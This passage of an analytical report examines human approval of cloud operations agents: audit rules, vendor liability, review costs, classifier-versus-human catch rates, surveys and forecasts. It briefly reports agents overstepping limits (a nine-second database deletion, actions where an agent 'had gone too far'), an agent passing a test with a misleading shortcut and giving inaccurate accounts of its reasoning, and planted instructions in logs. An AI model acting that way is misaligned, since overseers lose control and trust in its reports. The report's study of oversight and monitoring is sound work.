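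Making an agent more accurate doesn't satisfy these rules, because they concern who approves a change and what evidence remains. Adding an approval button may not satisfy them either. In Microsoft's example with the storage connection string, different people request and approve the change. A first-line engineer asks for the fix and the agent drafts a plan. The engineer's role doesn't allow approval, so the plan goes to an administrator, and the agent makes the change only after the administrator agrees.

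In Takayama's test on AWS, the same person requested and approved the change. That was fine for a demonstration, but an auditor might object to it at a bank. The operator could answer that the agent found the fault and wrote the repair, so the operator was reviewing work they hadn't done. The auditor could reply that software can't hold a duty, and that one employee controlled the whole change. Without settled practice, a regulated company is safer having a second person approve changes.

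Agents that act under the user's identity, as Google's and Pulumi's do, are harder to audit. Unless the company keeps other records, the log may show the same name for the request, the approval and the change.

In its guidance on oversight, AWS recommends logging who made each review decision, when and why. The log that Microsoft describes for SRE Agent leaves out the approver's reasons, so a company whose auditors want them has to record them elsewhere. Microsoft suggests that companies with formal change management could have the agent open a work item instead of making the change. People then approve the change through their usual process, which is somewhat slower but leaves a record the company's auditors already understand.

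AWS also keeps people in the process when it addresses regulated customers. Its walkthrough for financial services connects Kiro, a security agent and DevOps Agent in one pipeline, in which every change has human approval and traceable evidence.

Standing approval can be compatible with segregation of duties, since organisations have long preapproved standard changes, but one person should write the rule that grants the approval and another should approve that rule. Azure's roles don't guarantee this separation, because Authors can apparently set their own response plans to Autonomous. A bank that used autonomous plans would need an administrator to review each one before it took effect.

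### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

AWS tells users of FinOps Agent that they are responsible for "all decisions made, advice given, actions taken", as well as for failures to act. If a customer's engineer deletes a standby server because it was listed as idle in a ticket, AWS's position is that the customer bears the loss. AWS advises customers to check the agent's output, with human review where appropriate.

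For the agent now called Ops Agent, AWS divided responsibilities in June 2026, before the agent could make changes:

| AWS is responsible for | The customer is responsible for |
|---|---|
| Security of the data the agent retrieves | Who may use the agent |
| Security of its built-in tools | The permissions in its roles |
| The infrastructure it runs on | Any outside tools the customer connects |
| | Whether the data it reads can be trusted |

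Customers can't fully meet the last of these duties, which is to connect only data that is unlikely to contain planted instructions. A web shop's logs, for example, inevitably include text that visitors have typed. In June, the first safeguard AWS listed against such instructions was that the agent's tools could not change resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. Customers who have allowed the agent to make changes since August no longer have that protection. They depend on the limits AWS places on each approved operation, and on their own operator to reject a harmful proposal.

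Under this division, AWS would probably be responsible if a built-in tool made a different change from the one the operator approved. The customer would be responsible for a role that was too broad. The division doesn't cover a wrong diagnosis by the language model. If AWS applied the rule it states for FinOps Agent, the customer would bear that loss too, particularly if an operator had approved the change. Documentation is not a contract, though, and a large customer may be able to negotiate different terms.

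Approval also lets a company trace a mistake to a person, because AWS logs who approved each action. This is useful to an auditor but hard on someone who had thirty seconds at 3:47 AM to read a command. AWS's oversight guidance recommends that each approval request include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's previous actions. A company that holds operators responsible for their approvals should check that its agent's requests include all four.

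## How soon operators will audit outcomes instead of approving actions

By the end of 2027, most companies with operations agents will probably have stopped requiring a person to approve each restart and rollback. They will probably still require approval for deletions, new permissions and large purchases for years after that. The best evidence on how people's approval habits change comes from programmers, who have worked with agents longer than operators have.

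### What programmers do after months of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Programmers with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had largely moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

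In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for most of its customers. A second language model, called a classifier, now checks risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) attributes the change to users approving 97% of the agent's requests. But they rejected 39% of its plans, so they seem to pay attention to larger decisions.

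Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The classifier judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Combining their judgement with the classifier's would have stopped just six more commands than the classifier alone.

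These testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so an operator responsible for a live shop would probably do better. The classifier also does worse on less obvious cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of these misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since customers who don't have to approve each step can leave its models running for hours.

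### How far coding habits carry over to production

A coding agent usually edits a copy of the code. Tests and colleagues can catch its mistakes before customers see them, and version control can restore the old files. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes software unusually easy to supervise and that people in other fields may hand over control more slowly.

Interrupting an agent also works only if someone is watching and the action takes long enough for them to stop it. Operators may be asleep when an agent acts at night, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

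Anthropic's classifier blocks production deployments by default, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But some operators already use Claude Code, since Anthropic classifies 17% of its sessions as operating software. Many operators will therefore have used automatic approval in Claude Code for months before they choose a setting for a cloud operations agent.

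### What operators report

The most useful independent survey comes from the technology news site VentureBeat. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the answers of 140 people in August 2026. At 27% of their organisations, some low-risk agents could already change production systems without human review. Another 20% were working to allow this within a year, 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, and 16% had no autonomous agents.

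Among organisations that used such agents, the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. Companies rarely change policy that fast, and both groups of respondents were self-selected, so some of the increase is probably due to differences in who answered. The questions covered agents that release code as well as operations agents.

A survey by Riverbed, which sells monitoring software, found that 90% of companies want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years. Yet in the same survey, 77% hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval, according to *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026). Technical specialists favoured supervision more than their managers did.

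Cisco (2026), which sells network equipment, reports that 80% of its 1,396 respondents accept "high or full AI autonomy" on production networks. It also reports that all of them want approval gates. Many respondents apparently call an agent highly autonomous even if it needs approval before acting, which would reconcile Cisco's 80% with Riverbed's 77%.

According to the security company Darktrace, 14% of security professionals currently let AI take some remedial actions independently, and 70% let it act only with approval. *Pulse of Agentic AI 2026*, from the monitoring vendor Dynatrace, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions.

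Small companies are more sceptical of autonomous action than large ones. They have fewer people to approve changes, but also fewer to fix a bad one. In a survey of more than 1,300 practitioners, Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) finds that 35% of respondents at companies with up to 100 employees were sceptical of autonomous action or saw no value in it, compared with 16% at companies with more than 1,000 employees.

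### What approval costs

Suppose an agent proposes 400 actions a day, such as resizing servers and restarting programs, and an operator needs three minutes to review each one. The reviews take 20 hours a day. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, there are eight errors, and reviewers who catch half of them prevent four. Each prevented error therefore costs five hours. The number of actions cancels out:

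hours per prevented error = review hours per action ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)

In this example, the break-even harm per error is 0.05 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = 5 hours of operator time. At $100 an hour, reviewing everything costs $2,000 a day and is worthwhile only if the average error does more than $500 of harm.

| Average harm of an error | Harm prevented per day | Cost of review | Net benefit |
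|---|---|---|---|
| $50, a needless restart | $200 | $2,000 | −$1,800 |
| $500, an hour of wasted capacity | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $5,000, a short outage | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 |

Reviewers may catch fewer than half the errors. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, and at that rate it takes about 18 hours of review to prevent one error. Late in a session they caught 5%, which raises the time to 50 hours and costs $5,000 per prevented error.

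A company could instead review only the dangerous actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample of customer traffic were irreversible. At that rate, about three of the 400 actions each day would be irreversible. An operator could spend 20 minutes on each, or about an hour a day in total. If the operator caught 90% of the errors, preventing each one would take about 18 hours of review, or $1,850. That is more than in the first example, but small compared with the cost of losing an orders database.

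During an outage, the wait usually costs more than the operator's time. Suppose the web shop loses $100 a minute while checkout is slow, and the operator takes ten minutes to answer. The delay costs $1,000 and the review itself another $5. Approval then pays only if the harm of a wrong repair exceeds

($1,000 + $5) ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)

If an agent errs 2% of the time and approvers catch half the errors, approval is worth its cost once a wrong action does about $100,000 of harm. A mistaken rollback will seldom do that much damage, though a deletion could. But operations agents are not yet that reliable. The best one in the Incident-Arena benchmark failed 36% of its attempts, and at that error rate the threshold falls to about $5,600. Requiring approval for rollbacks is therefore reasonable today, but the case for it will weaken quickly as agents improve.

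### What could speed up the change

Agents are improving fast. The best ITBench-AA score rose from 47% to 56% between May and November 2026. At that pace it would reach 90% in the autumn of 2028, but a trend drawn from two scores is very rough.

Other measures are rising faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). It measures length by the time a skilled person would need. Public models now succeed about half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours.

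That finding doesn't translate directly into reliable repairs. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, then

chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 27 hours)

For a one-hour repair, the formula gives 97%. The best agent scored 64% on Incident-Arena, which would match the formula only if each repair there took an engineer about 17 hours. That is implausible, so repairing a live system evidently involves difficulties that METR's mostly self-contained software tasks lack. Still, if the trend continues, models available at the end of 2027 will handle software tasks about 12 times as long as those today's models can handle, and some of that progress should carry over to repairs.

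Attackers also give companies a reason to speed up approvals, since a patch that takes a week to approve may come too late. An agent could at least isolate an infected server immediately, and an operator can reverse that. Darktrace's 14% figure suggests most security teams have not taken even this step.

Their existing workload will also lead teams that have to approve hundreds of actions to look for ways to approve fewer. Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* puts the median share of time that reliability engineers spend on toil, meaning repetitive manual work, at 34%, up from 20% a year earlier. The survey dates from the summer of 2025 and had 418 responses, according to Business Wire.

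### What could slow it down

In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of the organisations that test AI before release had seen an agent or AI feature pass those tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Outages at Amazon in March led to reports of a new sign-off rule, which the company denied.

Outcome audits also require measurements that many companies don't have. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages but 56% can't measure the quality of their output. A team that can't tell whether its agent was right can't audit outcomes, so it has good reason to keep approving actions.

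Preparation takes time as well. In Riverbed's survey, only 41% of companies considered their systems ready for autonomous operations, and they had automated 19% of their IT operations. Dynatrace reports that 45% of companies find it difficult to define when an agent may act alone and when it needs approval. Companies have to write those rules for each service, and several departments usually have to agree on them.

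Liability also makes managers cautious. Vendors leave most of the responsibility with the customer, and a manager who switches off approval may take the blame for whatever follows. Keeping the approval step spreads the blame without necessarily preventing the mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Rules on segregation of duties will keep some banks and insurers from making the shift until auditors accept standing approvals for agents.

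### What vendors and analysts predict

AWS CEO Matt Garman said on 1 December 2026 that companies will use agents only for small tasks if they can't trust them (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*). Furrier (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, quoted him the same day calling agents the "super users of the cloud today". AWS earns money when agents use more computing, and Greenlight is its answer to the trust problem.

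NeuBird's chief executive, Gou Rao, predicted in July that operators would spend more time deciding which actions agents may take alone and which need a human checkpoint (NeuBird AI, 2026). Google's *AI in SRE* also predicts that reliability engineers will move from responding to incidents to designing guardrails and governing agents. Both companies sell such agents. Neither prediction has a deadline, so neither can be clearly disproved.

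Cisco's prediction is easier to check. Cisco reports that 84% of its respondents expect to run their networks under an "AI-led model" within twelve months, which means during 2027. Cisco would profit from the new equipment and software this requires. Respondents could also call a network AI-led while people still approve each change, much as they seem to do with "high autonomy".

Leaders in Dynatrace's survey expect humans and AI to split IT work evenly. Dynatrace's *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering 2026* (2026) cites a prediction by Gartner, which sells advice to technology buyers, that 80% of enterprises will adopt site reliability engineering practices by 2028, up from 30% in 2024. Wider adoption would give more companies the measurements they need to audit outcomes, but Gartner's forecast doesn't cover how many will stop approving actions.

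Some vendors expect people to keep approving certain actions. F5's *Your next SRE might be a machine* says companies let AI move fast where they can observe and reverse its actions quickly, but still require human oversight for security and compliance. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, said at re:Invent that an agent should pick its plan "but definitely not its permissions". These remarks are somewhat more credible because both companies would benefit from selling more automation.

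### Forecasts for the end of 2027 and 2029

Each forecast below could be settled by a survey of at least 300 companies whose operations agents can change production systems. Researchers should ask each company whether it lets an agent carry out the action in the forecast without a person approving that particular case. Companies that rely on standing approval or a check by another AI model count as a yes. The forecast comes true if at least half say yes. If there are several such surveys, the one run by the group with the least commercial interest in the answer should decide.

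| Action in production | What the survey should ask about | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible repair | Restarting a service or rolling back a release | 60% | 92% |
| Network change | Changing a route or a firewall rule | 20% | 65% |
| Permission change | Giving a person or program new access | 8% | 35% |
| Deletion | Deleting a database or store that holds customers' data | 4% | 20% |
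| Large purchase | Committing at least $100,000 for a year or more | 3% | 15% |

**Reversible repairs.** About a third of the agent-using organisations in VentureBeat's survey allow some unreviewed changes, and another quarter are working towards it. If most of the second group succeed, close to half will allow such changes by the end of 2027. Microsoft advises customers to switch familiar repairs to Autonomous mode after two to four weeks. AWS still requires approval for every change, but recommends lighter oversight for low-risk actions in its guidance. The chance for 2027 is only 60% because a widely reported outage caused by an agent could easily delay many companies by a year.

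A wrong network route can cut operators off from the service they need to repair it. According to LeMagIT's *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026), agents still mostly advise network teams, although autonomous systems are becoming more common. Networks are well suited to formal proofs because software can work out in advance which machines a new route or rule would connect. By 2029, many companies will probably let an agent make a change that has passed such a check, at least on a single application's network.

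**Permission changes.** Companies will probably let agents remove unused access much sooner than grant new access, so the survey should ask only about granting it. If removing access breaks a program, someone will notice, but excess access can go unnoticed for years. Auditors also pay close attention to who can grant access. The 2029 figure is as high as 35% mainly because people may no longer be able to review every request as companies run more agents, each with its own role.

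**Deletions.** AWS and Microsoft would probably have to drop their bans on deletion for this forecast to come true. Requiring approval adds little burden, because deleting a customer database is rare and seldom urgent. The most likely way to reach 20% is longer recovery periods. If every cloud provider kept deleted databases for 30 days, deleting one would be much closer to reversible.

**Large purchases.** If a company makes one large commitment a year, a person can approve it in an afternoon, so an agent gains almost nothing by acting faster. Finance departments also set spending limits for employees, and a company is unlikely to give an agent a higher limit than the engineer who runs it has. Agents will buy many more small commitments without approval, as services such as nOps already do, but only single purchases of at least $100,000 count here.

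The figures for 2029 are the least certain. Models may be far more reliable than any operator by then, so companies might keep human approval only where a law or an auditor requires it. But a few serious failures could lead to laws that require approval even for restarts. Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, saying this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It also sells agents, which gives it a commercial reason to oppose such laws.

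### When another agent chooses what people see

Thorough audits can take longer than approvals. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. Reading them takes about half an hour. At that level of detail, auditing one day's 400 actions would take an operator 200 hours, ten times as long as approving them.

Checking only the results is quicker but misses some errors. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of flies. It used one fly to stand for the whole group, and its answer passed the test because that fly happened to move at about the average speed. A restart that clears an alert without fixing the memory leak that caused it would also pass a results-only audit.

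Companies will therefore have other agents select or grade the cases, as AWS's automatic Reviews already do for a sample of investigations. Passi and Singh warn against leaving the audit to the agent that did the work, because its account of its own reasoning is often incomplete or wrong. A separate agent is better, though it may miss the same errors if both run on the same model. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see the coding agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to approve a bad action. For the same reason, an auditing agent could work from telemetry and a list of commands.

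A good grader can still mislead the people who rely on it. Suppose eight of the day's 400 actions were wrong, and the grader flags 20 actions for an operator to read, including seven of the eight. If a software update then makes the grader worse and it flags only four of the eight, the operator will see fewer errors and may conclude that the operations agent has improved.

To detect a decline in the grader, a conventional program can pick some of the other 380 actions at random for the operator to read as well. At 20 a day, the operator would read 400 in a month of 20 working days, and would find about one missed error while the grader was good and about four after it got worse. However, at half an hour each, the random cases alone would take ten hours a day. Reading five a day would take two and a half hours, but it would take about four times as long to detect a decline.

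In an audit arranged this way, people keep the most important roles. They decide what counts as harm, review some cases that no agent chose, and can take away the operations agent's authority whatever the grader reports. If they see only a score and the cases the grader selected, the audit is automated, even if a manager signs it. That may be acceptable for resizing servers, where each mistake is small, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that grants permissions.

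Auditors also need to know what a good repair looks like. An operator who has never diagnosed a slow checkout will struggle to tell whether an agent restarted the right service. Companies can maintain that skill by breaking a test copy of their system a few times a year and having people repair it without the agent. Google, however, calls it counterproductive to artificially preserve manual intervention skills once AI handles routine mitigation.
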